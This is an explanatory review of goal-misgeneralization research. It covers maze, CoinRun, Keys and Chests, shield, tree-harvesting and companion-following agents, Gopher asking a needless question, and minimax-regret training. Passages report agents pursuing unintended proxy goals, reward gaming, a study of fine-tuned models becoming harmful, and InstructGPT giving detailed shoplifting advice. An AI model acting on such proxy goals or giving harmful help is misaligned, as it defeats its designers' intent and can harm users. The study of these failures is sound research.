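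By these standards, the maze network provides moderate evidence for cheese as a goal, since editing one position can redirect the agent through a series of turns. The evidence for the corner is weaker, because although adding the top-right vector sends the agent there, nobody has found channels that mark the corner as a target and redirect the agent when edited. Yet people who say this agent learned the wrong goal mean the corner. A recurrent network trained on the same mazes would be a good test. If it planned as the Sokoban networks do, researchers could see whether it builds its paths backwards from the cheese or from the corner.

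## Colour or shape: a preference traced to an input channel

The cheese agent had to choose between an object and a place. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues made location uninformative by placing objects at random in both training and testing. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

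The agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, but the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. Nothing in training made colour or shape more important, so neither choice is a mistake by the training reward. Langosco and colleagues call this "observation ambiguity" and count it as goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines. In CoinRun, the coin was still in the level and still carried the reward, so an agent that ran past it missed that reward. In the mazes, the training reward doesn't determine which object was right, so the designer has to specify it.

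### How strong is the 89%?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce the result with the original code and noticed that objects were sometimes invisible in the agent's input. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels, but the agent gets a 64 × 64 version. In the largest mazes, a square shrinks to two or three pixels on a side, and a thin line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

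Consider an agent that doesn't care about colour or shape. It goes to whichever object it can see, and chooses at random if it sees both or neither. It would take the gem in

$$0.5+\tfrac12(0.8-0.5)=65\%$$

of mazes. The standard error on the 89% is about 3 percentage points, so the agent really did favour the gem, but by less than a comparison with 50% suggests. The rule for leaving out mazes also worked in one direction only. When the gem lay on the only route to the red line, even an agent heading for the line would have reached the gem first, and those mazes apparently stayed in the count.

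Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler environment. Every maze was 5 × 5 squares and had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours. Reaching either object ended the episode. A training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

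The researchers measured each agent's preference and capability over 1,000 new mazes. Preference was the share of mazes in which the agent reached one object before the other. Capability was the average episode length, about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random. The mazes are so small that agents often step on objects by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treat a score of 80% as a full preference.

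The researchers' first agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most strongly preferred the gem to the red line, though several capable agents had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem.

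A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because the green line isn't yellow either.

### Yellow as two signals

The network receives each picture as three colour channels, one each for red, green and blue. Each channel is a grid of numbers from 0 to 255. Yellow has no channel of its own and is represented by full red and full green.

| | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
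|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a black background, the yellow line is bright in the red and green channels and missing from the blue one, so an agent can find it with red alone or green alone. If the agent uses only green, it can't distinguish the red line from the background, so it goes to the gem. The green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training in that channel, while the gem is equally bright but has the wrong outline, so the agent may well prefer the green line. An agent that uses only red should do the opposite in both tests.

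The original mazes have textured backgrounds whose colours are spread unevenly across the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this is why agents chose the gem over the red line more consistently than over the green line. To test this, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more alike. The difference also disappeared on grey backgrounds, though more of those agents lost some of their capability.

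A toy formula makes it easier to see how colour and shape can combine. Let $r$, $g$ and $b$ be 1 if an object is bright in that channel and 0 if not, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a line and 0 for a gem. Suppose the agent goes to the object with the higher score

$$w_R\,r+w_G\,g+w_B\,b+s\,\ell.$$

Training on a yellow line only requires $w_R+w_G+s$ to be large. How the total divides among the three is open, just as it was for the coin and the wall in CoinRun. The division determines the choices in the test:

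- the yellow gem beats the red line if $w_G>s$;
- the yellow gem beats the green line if $w_R>s$;
- the green line beats the red line if $w_G>w_R$.

An agent with $w_G>s>w_R$ seems to go by colour in the first test and by shape in the second, although the same weights produce both choices. (The formula is crude. A line that the agent can't see shouldn't earn any points for its shape.)

### Yellow things or one channel?

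"It wants yellow things" and "it responds to one colour channel" both fit the original result. They separate when the objects have other colours.

| What guides the agent | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants yellow things | Gem | Gem | No preference |
| It wants lines | Red line | Green line | No preference |
| It uses the red channel | Red line | Gem | Red line |
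| It uses the green channel | Gem | Green line | Green line |

The last column gives the cleanest test because the two lines have the same shape and neither is yellow. Among the agents trained on black backgrounds, about as many preferred the red line as preferred the green one. Many others had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

If the channel also explains the choice between gem and line, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a regression across the 100 agents and got an $R^2$ of 0.56, so an agent's preference between the two lines accounts for more than half of the variation in what had looked like a preference for colour over shape. Noise can't explain all of the rest, because each agent's score was measured over 1,000 mazes and is accurate to within a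 couple of percentage points.

So the channel prediction mostly held, and "it wants yellow things" failed for many agents. But some agents fit neither explanation. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. In the toy formula, that means $s>w_G>w_R$. This agent apparently learned the shape, with a weaker preference for green.

The evidence that the agents rely on particular colour channels comes from their choices. Each filter in the network's first layer has separate weights for red, green and blue, so a more direct check would be to zero the weights for one channel at a time. An agent that relies on green should then fail to detect the yellow line when the green weights are zeroed, but not when the red weights are.

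One result seems to contradict the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the line. In that channel, a yellow line looks identical to the red one, so the agents should have chosen a yellow line over a red gem. Instead, they split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

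In another test, the same agents had to choose between a red line and a green or blue one, and some took the red line more than 80% of the time. An agent that ignored the other line would take the red one less often, so these agents seem to have avoided the green or blue line. The researchers suggest that the agents may have mistaken green and blue lines for walls. Yellow also contains green, so the same agents might avoid a yellow line too. If so, the agents that avoid the green line most should be the ones that choose the red gem, which one could check from the existing scores.

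These results are consistent with the agents having a goal. An agent that goes to whatever is bright in the green channel still has a navigational target, and it gets there in about four steps (though a 5 × 5 maze without dead ends doesn't demand much navigation). A defender of the goal account can say that the goal was "things that are bright in green" all along. That description predicts the choices well, but the researchers could only arrive at it by using the correlation account to work out which feature the agent responds to.

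The finding may also be specific to simple pictures. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect that agents with more complex vision would show a real preference between colour and shape, and Brown and Young found that shape influenced their own maze agents more than colour did.

### One agent in 512

To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed between runs. White is bright in all three channels, so agents have more ways to detect the line. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects.

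Agent-439 was the only agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Two agents didn't prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and did well in every test. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, and was strongly drawn to purple lines.

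The researchers searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so it isn't surprising that they found something. But 1,000 mazes per pair are enough to show that Agent-439's preference was real. It is much less certain how common such agents are, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

### Forecasts when the seed is unknown

For the red line and the yellow gem, results from the 100 retrained agents mostly support the consistency across seeds that Langosco and colleagues reported. But the test with the green line showed that agents that had made the same choice in the first test could differ in what they had learned. The same could be true of CoinRun, where agents that all run past the coin may do so for different reasons.

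Anyone who knows only the training set-up has to make the same forecast for every agent it produces. If half of the agents prefer the red line and half the green, a forecast that names one colour will be right half the time, whether it mentions goals or features. The correlation account is somewhat better for listing the possibilities, since the table of pixel values identifies red and green as the channels an agent might use, but it doesn't settle which one a particular agent will use. The best forecast from the training data is therefore a probability, and improving on it requires testing the agent itself. According to the regression, knowing how an agent chooses between the red and green lines reduces the typical error by about a third when predicting its score for the gem and the red line.

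Because the seed also changed the training mazes, these agents didn't see exactly the same data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, varied the initial weights and the order of the data separately. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training strings perfectly: check for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or check that the brackets nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings where the rules disagree, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data often changed accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

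When training stops can also matter. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that its networks' training loss was stable and nearly the same for every seed, but with some seeds, accuracy on out-of-distribution examples kept rising and falling as training continued.

It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open language models on insecure code to see whether they would also become harmful in unrelated conversations. In three of the models, the effect was statistically significant with only one of two seeds, but it had the same direction with both, which weakens the evidence for seed dependence.

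Other results suggest that chance matters less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds grew more similar late in training, while those of smaller models never did. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs of fairly small language models and reports that training was highly consistent, with a few outlier runs. But models can agree on nearly all ordinary text and still differ in the rare situations where two rules give different answers, as the bracket networks did.

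Li and colleagues also tried to forecast which rule a network would follow without testing it on strings where the rules disagree. One forecast used only the training settings, such as the number of layers. Given one network that follows the nesting rule and one that doesn't, it ranked them correctly 95% of the time when similar networks had been available for fitting, but only 54% of the time for settings the fitting hadn't covered. A second forecast, based on whether part of the network tracked the nesting of brackets in ordinary training strings, was right 85% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. Looking inside the trained network therefore helped most for settings the fitting hadn't covered. It did not always identify the cause, though, since disabling one kind of nesting tracker made the networks follow the nesting rule more closely.

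## Keys, shields, companions and redundant questions: the other documented cases

In Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from the Procgen game Heist, the proxy is a means to the reward, unlike the places, directions and colours that happened to go with the reward in CoinRun and the mazes. The agent moves through a maze and picks up keys, which then appear in an inventory in the top right corner of the picture. It earns nothing for the keys themselves, but if it reaches a chest while it has one, the chest opens, one key disappears from the inventory and the agent gets a reward.

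The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which delayed some of its reward. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible, "while sometimes visiting chests". They suggest that the agent learned this partly because it picked up keys more often than it opened chests.

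They show the average reward only in a graph, where it is much lower in the test mazes than in training. Part of that gap may come from the mazes, because the number of keys or chests, whichever is smaller, limits how many chests an agent can open, and this limit may differ between the two kinds of maze. A fairer standard is the best possible route through the same maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* computes this route for a rebuilt version of the game, with either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, by checking 21,600 orders in which an agent could collect them. On the best route, the agent sometimes picks up a second key before opening its first chest because the key is close by, so carrying a spare key isn't always a mistake.

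### Chasing keys it already has

The agent's most informative behavior is that it occasionally spends the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, leaving the remaining chests closed. Langosco and colleagues mention this in half a sentence and don't say how often it happens.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggests a proxy goal under which the agent acts as if it received $1-\eta$ for each key it picks up and $\eta$ for each chest it opens, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If $\eta$ is small, long detours for surplus keys make sense. But no value of $\eta$ makes it worthwhile to chase a key in the inventory, because the agent can't collect that key again, whereas opening a chest would still earn $\eta$. If the agent simply had this goal, it should turn to the chests once the maze has no keys left.

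A defender of the goal account can reply that the agent may want keys and mistake the inventory display for keys in the maze. But then the agent is heading for anything that looks like a key, as the correlation account predicts. A convolutional filter that detects keys in the maze will detect them in the inventory too. In training there was usually a chest to open with a key, so the agent probably seldom saw a long row of keys in the inventory and had little chance to learn to ignore one. The agent's persistence doesn't show a strong desire for keys either, because, like the CoinRun agent, it has no memory and can't notice that it has been failing to reach them.

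Hiding the inventory display would show whether it causes these episodes, and painting a key inside a wall would show whether any picture of a key attracts the agent.

The rebuilt game comes close to the first of these tests. It shows the agent its inventory in a separate input channel, so a key the agent is carrying no longer looks like a key in the maze. Agents trained almost entirely on mazes with few keys still collected too many when keys were plentiful, so the excessive collecting doesn't depend on confusing carried keys with keys in the maze. The researchers still found it difficult to define the proxy goal in this game, and measured the average number of keys the agent carried instead.

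### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues built a similar case on a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. If the agent has a shield when it is caught, it loses no points, and the monster and the shield both disappear. Monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent can't rely on outrunning them.

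The researchers trained one group of agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200. Monsters are nearly always around in the first 25 steps, so shields are valuable. Later, the agents have often destroyed all the monsters, and shields become useless. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting them anyway and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did almost exactly as well as those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

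For each training length, the researchers discarded the best and worst of ten agents and averaged the results of the other eight. They report these averages only in graphs.

Shah and colleagues describe a range from always preferring shields to preferring them only when there are monsters. They place the agents trained on short episodes somewhere in the middle, rather than ascribing one definite goal to them. Locating these agents more exactly requires specifying how much their attraction to shields weakens when the monsters disappear. That describes how the agents respond to features, so the goal account needs the correlation account to make a precise prediction here.

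The test also changed two things at once, since the monsters disappeared and the episode ran longer than any in training. These networks appear to have had memory, so the length could matter. Starting a short episode without monsters would separate the two effects. It would also help to watch an agent that already carries ten shields, the most the game allows. If its goal is to have shields, it has no reason to go to another, but if the sight of a shield attracts it, it may go anyway.

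### Cutting down the last tree

The tree-harvesting agent of Shah and colleagues has no separate test phase. It earns 1 point for each tree it chops down and keeps learning as it goes, so the researchers count all its past experience as training and whatever it faces now as the test. The grid holds up to 10 trees. When $n$ are standing, the chance that a new one appears in a given step is

$$\max\!\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

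A new tree appears about every 3.5 steps when nine trees are standing, and about every 12 steps when only one is. When none are left, a new tree takes a million steps on average to appear. So the agent can harvest quite heavily without much harm, as long as it never cuts the last tree.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything. As it improved, its reward rose, until it had cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the training grid. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave trees alone when few were standing and to chop mainly when there were at least seven. When the researchers set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the agent never recovered.

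The researchers say that the agent's goal at its first peak is to chop trees as fast as possible. But until then, chopping more had always brought more reward, so training had only pushed the policy toward more chopping. That is enough to predict the collapse without mentioning goals. The agent changed its behavior once it had experienced the consequences.

A measurement the researchers made for another purpose gives some idea of what the agent learned. They scored how strongly the agent tended to chop, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches a policy that always goes for trees. They replaced each felled tree immediately to keep the number of trees constant, so the agent gained nothing by leaving trees alone. The final agent still scored close to 0 with one to six trees on the grid. Its restraint apparently depends on how many trees it sees rather than on what happens when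 it cuts them, which makes the restraint a useful habit but only weak evidence of a goal of harvesting sustainably.

### Following a companion that is wrong

The most elaborate case arose by accident. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained an agent to learn from a companion in a three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, which it may follow in either direction. It always gains 1 point for the first sphere it visits. After that, it gains 1 for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one. A random guess at the order of five spheres is right one time in 12.

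In training, the companion was a bot that kept to the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. Training also required the network to predict the bot's position, which made it attend to the bot, but the agent got no reward for following it. The agent received its latest reward as an input, so it could in principle detect its mistakes.

The agent learned to follow the bot and to continue the route alone. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit it completed went in the direction the bot had shown it. But it also repeated incorrect routes after the bot had left. Shah and colleagues also tested the agent with a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. Over 100 runs, the agent kept following the bot and did far worse than a random policy, and worse than it would have done by standing still.

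The agent's behaviour is long and flexible. It gets around obstacles, copes with companions of different speeds and follows recordings of a human player, although it trained only with bots. The short description "it reproduces the demonstration" predicts hundreds of steps, including those where the agent continues the route alone, which "it steps towards the companion" can't explain.

Yet the agent's goal might still be reward, combined with an assumption that the companion is always right. Let $q$ be the probability it gives, before any penalties, to the companion being wrong. If each penalty is ten times as likely with a wrong companion as with a right one, then after $k$ penalties the odds that the companion is wrong are

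$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times 10^k.$$

Even if $q$ were one in a million, six penalties would make the odds about even. An agent that weighed the evidence like this would soon stop following. But if $q$ is exactly zero, no number of penalties makes a difference, and the companion was never deliberately misleading in training. So the agent either has no doubt at all about the companion or doesn't make this kind of inference, and we can't tell which from its behaviour.

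The agent may also lack the ability to do what the designers wanted. Shah and colleagues say that it should have noticed the penalties and explored to find the right order. But when Bhoopchand and colleagues left it without a companion from the start, it couldn't solve the task. Shah and colleagues don't report checking whether a little extra training would bring out that ability, as their definition requires.

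An agent from a simpler training run would be a better subject. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the later journal version, tracks how much an agent depends on its companion with the score

$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E},$$

where $E$ is the expert's score and the three $A$s are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, never, or for the first half only. An agent that can only follow gets $\tfrac12+\tfrac14=0.75$, one that also remembers the route gets about 1, and one that doesn't need the expert gets about 0. In a small, empty world with four spheres, the score rose to 0.75, then to nearly 1, and then fell back towards 0 as the agent learned to find the order by experiment. Researchers could pair this final agent with a misleading companion. If it still followed, they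 couldn't put that down to an inability to manage alone.

Bhoopchand and colleagues don't know whether the agent remembers a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres. They propose settling this by moving the spheres when the companion leaves, while keeping their order the same. An agent that remembers the order should go to the new positions.

The researchers also found a neuron in the network that becomes active whenever the agent is in a sphere. A penalty weakens this response when the agent is alone, but not in the example they give with a companion present. That fits the idea that the network gives less weight to penalties in company, though the evidence comes from a few episodes and the researchers didn't alter this neuron. Other neurons indicate whether the companion is present. The researchers replaced their values with random ones, but measured the effect only on a classifier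 reading the network's state, not on the agent's behavior. Setting these neurons to "absent" while a misleading companion is in view would show whether they control whether the agent follows it.

### Asking for the value of 6

Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from 2021, with ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $q+f$. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before giving the answer. The ten examples serve as training here, although they don't change the network's weights.

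The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. Gopher handled one and three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate $6+2$, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user typed 6. The prompt said the computer asks for the values of unknown variables, and $6+2$ has none. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

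Gopher's needless question is a single reply, so there is much less behavior to explain here than in the companion case. In all ten examples, the computer's first reply was a question, so Gopher may simply have learned that a question comes first. But it does more than copy that pattern, because it asks one question when there is one unknown and three when there are three.

A small change to the dialogue would distinguish the two descriptions. The researchers could write the computer's first reply themselves, such as "One moment", and let Gopher continue. Gopher should still ask a question if its goal is to ask at least one, but it should give the answer if it has learned that the first reply is a question.

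Gopher also made an arithmetic error in one published dialogue, where it evaluated $6+u$ with $u=-4$ and got −4. The team also tested whether a language model that normally summarized news would invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but it behaved too oddly for them to ascribe a simple goal to it, and they left the case out of the paper.

### A case the researchers could not classify

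OpenAI made InstructGPT, a 2022 model, by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human preferences so that it would be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice. GPT-3 had responded to the same question with more questions, so the tendency to answer came from the fine-tuning.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if it does no harm" lead to the same response, and that the model learned the first, simpler rule. But they call this only a "possible example", because the raters were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and may have preferred the advice on stealing. If so, the model did what its training rewarded, and the failure was specification gaming, caused by a faulty training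 signal, rather than goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings for such answers were inconsistent, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not.

The classification depends on how the raters would have scored a polite refusal. If they would have preferred it, the case looks like goal misgeneralization, and if not, like specification gaming. Neither result would show that the model has a goal of being informative. Evidence for such a goal would include behavior beyond answering, such as asking for missing details or finding another way to inform the user when the direct way is blocked.

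### How much there is for a goal to explain

| Case | What the agent does | Goal ascribed | Feature it may respond to | A test that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and Chests | Navigates a maze from key to key | Collect as many keys as possible | Anything that looks like a key | Paint a key inside a wall |
| Shields | Walks to nearby objects, many times | Collect shields as well as apples | The sight of a shield | Let the agent carry the maximum of ten |
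| Trees | Walks to trees and chops them | Chop as fast as possible | A tree within reach | Change how trees regrow and see whether it adapts without retraining |
| Companion | Follows and later repeats a long route | Imitate the demonstration | The companion's path | Move the spheres when the companion leaves |
| Gopher | Asks one needless question | Ask before answering | Being the first reply | Supply a first reply that isn't a question |
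| InstructGPT | Gives one detailed answer | Be informative, even when harmful | A request for information | Block the direct way of informing the user |

Shah and colleagues' "as if" definition of a goal covers all of these cases, and they also apply it to image classifiers. In their terms, a network that calls any animal in the snow a wolf has the unintended goal of detecting snow. For this network, "it learned the wrong goal" and "it followed a correlated feature" mean the same thing, because it gives each picture one label and has no route to choose or obstacle to get around.

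At the other extreme is their toy example of a program that books flights. It gives each flight a score

$$\theta_1\cdot\text{cost}+\theta_2\cdot\text{stops}+\theta_3\cdot\text{night}$$

and books the one with the highest score, having chosen the three weights to fit a customer's past choices. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The program happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2, which fit the same choices equally well, and so it books expensive night flights. Here "it learned the wrong goal" is literally true, because the program contains an objective that one can read, and changing a weight changes every later booking accordingly. None of the trained networks in the table comes with such a list of weights. For them, researchers have to infer the goal from behaviour, and only the companion case and, to a lesser extent, Keys and Chests offer enough varied behaviour to make the inference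 worthwhile.

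## What happens when the training correlation is weakened

The correlation account and the goal account both predict that an agent will go wrong less often when some training levels separate the reward from the feature that usually accompanies it. This is the clearest prediction of the correlation account, which says that the agent's actions depend on that feature. The goal account predicts it too, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal earns less reward on those levels. The prediction has held in every game where researchers have tested it. To tell the accounts apart, it is more informative to look at how much separation is needed and whether an agent that has seen only a few kinds of separated level also copes with other kinds.

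### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different percentages of the training levels. When it was random in only 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, the agents ran past it much less often, and higher percentages reduced the failures further. The results appear only in a graph, from which one reader of the 2021 version estimated that 2% cut the failures to about a third.

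Those levels probably account for a larger share of the agent's training steps than of its training levels. Missing the coin doesn't end the level, so an agent pressing against the end wall stays there until the 1,000-step time limit. Suppose a successful run takes 100 steps and the agent misses the coin in one level out of 100. The 99 successful runs take 9,900 steps and the failed one takes 1,000, so about 9% of the agent's experience comes from the one level where running right earned nothing.

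Shah and colleagues separated the coin from the end of the level by moving it a short way in most levels instead of a long way in a few. In one setting, the coin was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level with equal probability. Agents trained this way also collected the coin when it could be anywhere in the level. Agents trained with the coin always at the end earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, so they apparently collected coins only by accident. These results are averages over ten seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

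The goal account does well here because "it learned to get the coin" implies that the agent will get a coin halfway along the level, which does not follow from "its actions depend on coins in the last fifth of the level." But a simpler explanation is that the picture scrolls with the agent, so a coin 40% of the way along looks much like one 80% of the way along, and a network that responds to one will probably respond to the other. The maze is a harder test because the agent sees the whole layout at once, so cheese in a new place appears in a new part of the picture.

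### Widening the cheese region

Langosco and colleagues also compared maze agents trained with the cheese placed within regions of different sizes, up to 16 × 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer always earns the reward once the region is larger than one square.

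Heading for the corner remains useful even when the cheese can appear anywhere in a 10 × 10 region there. That region covers only 16% of a 25 × 25 maze, and any cheese inside it is at least 15 squares above the agent's starting point and 15 squares to the right. In a large maze, the agent can therefore begin almost every run by heading for the corner and look for the cheese only towards the end. The cheese is also hard to see in the largest mazes.

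Neither account predicted that the corner would matter for so long. On the simplest goal account, training should replace the goal of reaching the corner once pursuing it reduces reward. The correlation account does no better if agents use only the feature that correlates best with reward, because the cheese correlated perfectly with reward at every region size. If agents instead combine several features, relying on each according to how useful it is and how easy it is to detect, the corner's influence should fade gradually as the region grows, which is what happened. But this version of the correlation account could have explained a quick fade just as well, since nobody had measured beforehand how easily the network detects cheese or corners.

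### Why an average can hide rare levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains mathematically why a few separated levels may not be enough, and proposes a training objective that should work even when they are rare. A policy's return is the total reward it can expect in a level, with later rewards discounted. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than a chosen amount. When the proxy is the corner, levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, and most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

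Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximizes the average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. Training never optimizes perfectly, so if it stops anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it may stop at this policy. If a share $\beta$ of the levels the agent later faces is distinguishing, the policy's average return on those later levels can fall short of the best possible by more than $\beta C$.

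The alternative objective uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax regret training aims to minimize a policy's highest regret across all levels. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so that minimum is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, however rare the level was in training.

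For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, reaching it is worth 1, and we ignore discounting. One agent always goes to the corner. Another tries to reach the cheese but fails 2% of the time in every level.

| Agent | Average return in training | Worst regret in any level | Return when the cheese is never in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
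| Goes to the cheese, fails 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Maximizing the average favours the first agent and minimizing the worst regret favours the second.

The objective's use of regret rather than return matters. When the researchers instead tried maximizing the return in the worst level, the program that chose the training levels filled most of its collection with mazes where walls cut off the cheese, since no agent can earn anything there. In most settings, about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents learned so little that they failed even in ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so selecting for high regret does not favor it.

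The first result shows only that a misgeneralizing policy can be nearly optimal; whether training finds one still depends on inductive bias. The second result is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level, as in CoinRun, because every policy may then have some unavoidable regret.

### Results in three gridworlds

The researchers tested both objectives in three games on 13 × 13 grids. Two were the rebuilt versions of the corner maze and of Keys and Chests. In the third, a mouse has to reach cheese that usually lies on a dish, and touching the dish without the cheese ends the episode with no reward. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

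| Game | Separated training levels | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|
| Corner maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish placed independently | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 10 keys and 3 chests instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Coin in a random place | 2% gave a large improvement; smaller shares untested |

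So the 2% figure from CoinRun is not a general threshold for how much variety is enough. The games differ in too many ways for the table alone to explain why their results vary.

A program can't check the regret in every possible level, so the methods in the experiments kept a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on levels from it. The simpler method could only reuse levels it had drawn from the training distribution. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also made altered copies, for instance by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments these edits never moved the cheese out of the corner, so ACCEL could make new distinguishing levels only by altering existing ones.

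In the corner maze, all the regret methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The best combination was ACCEL with an exact calculation of the highest possible return in each level. It worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 1 in 100,000. It failed when there were no distinguishing levels, but ACCEL prevented this failure when edits could move the cheese.

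The best possible return in a level can rarely be calculated exactly outside small games, so the researchers instead estimated it as the highest return the agent had ever obtained there. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom gets a high return by luck when there are only three chests, so the estimate was too low, the regret looked small, and ACCEL passed over the levels the agent most needed. Regret methods had smaller flaws in the other games. When the researchers moved the cheese around a fixed maze, some agents trained with these methods still failed to get it when it was in certain places.

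In the dish game, the researchers extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million. The agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, but with smaller shares they never did as well as agents trained by most of the regret methods for 200 million steps. This doesn't settle whether the share of distinguishing levels matters or only their total number, because 1,500 million steps at a share of 0.01% contain only about three-quarters as many of these levels as 200 million steps at 0.1%.

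### Six copies of the dish

The most useful experiment for comparing the two accounts is in an appendix. These agents receive a stack of grids instead of a coloured picture, with one grid each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. In the main experiments, the researchers marked the dish with six identical grids to encourage agents to rely on it. When they used only one, even ordinary training was fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels. The extra copies made training much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish.

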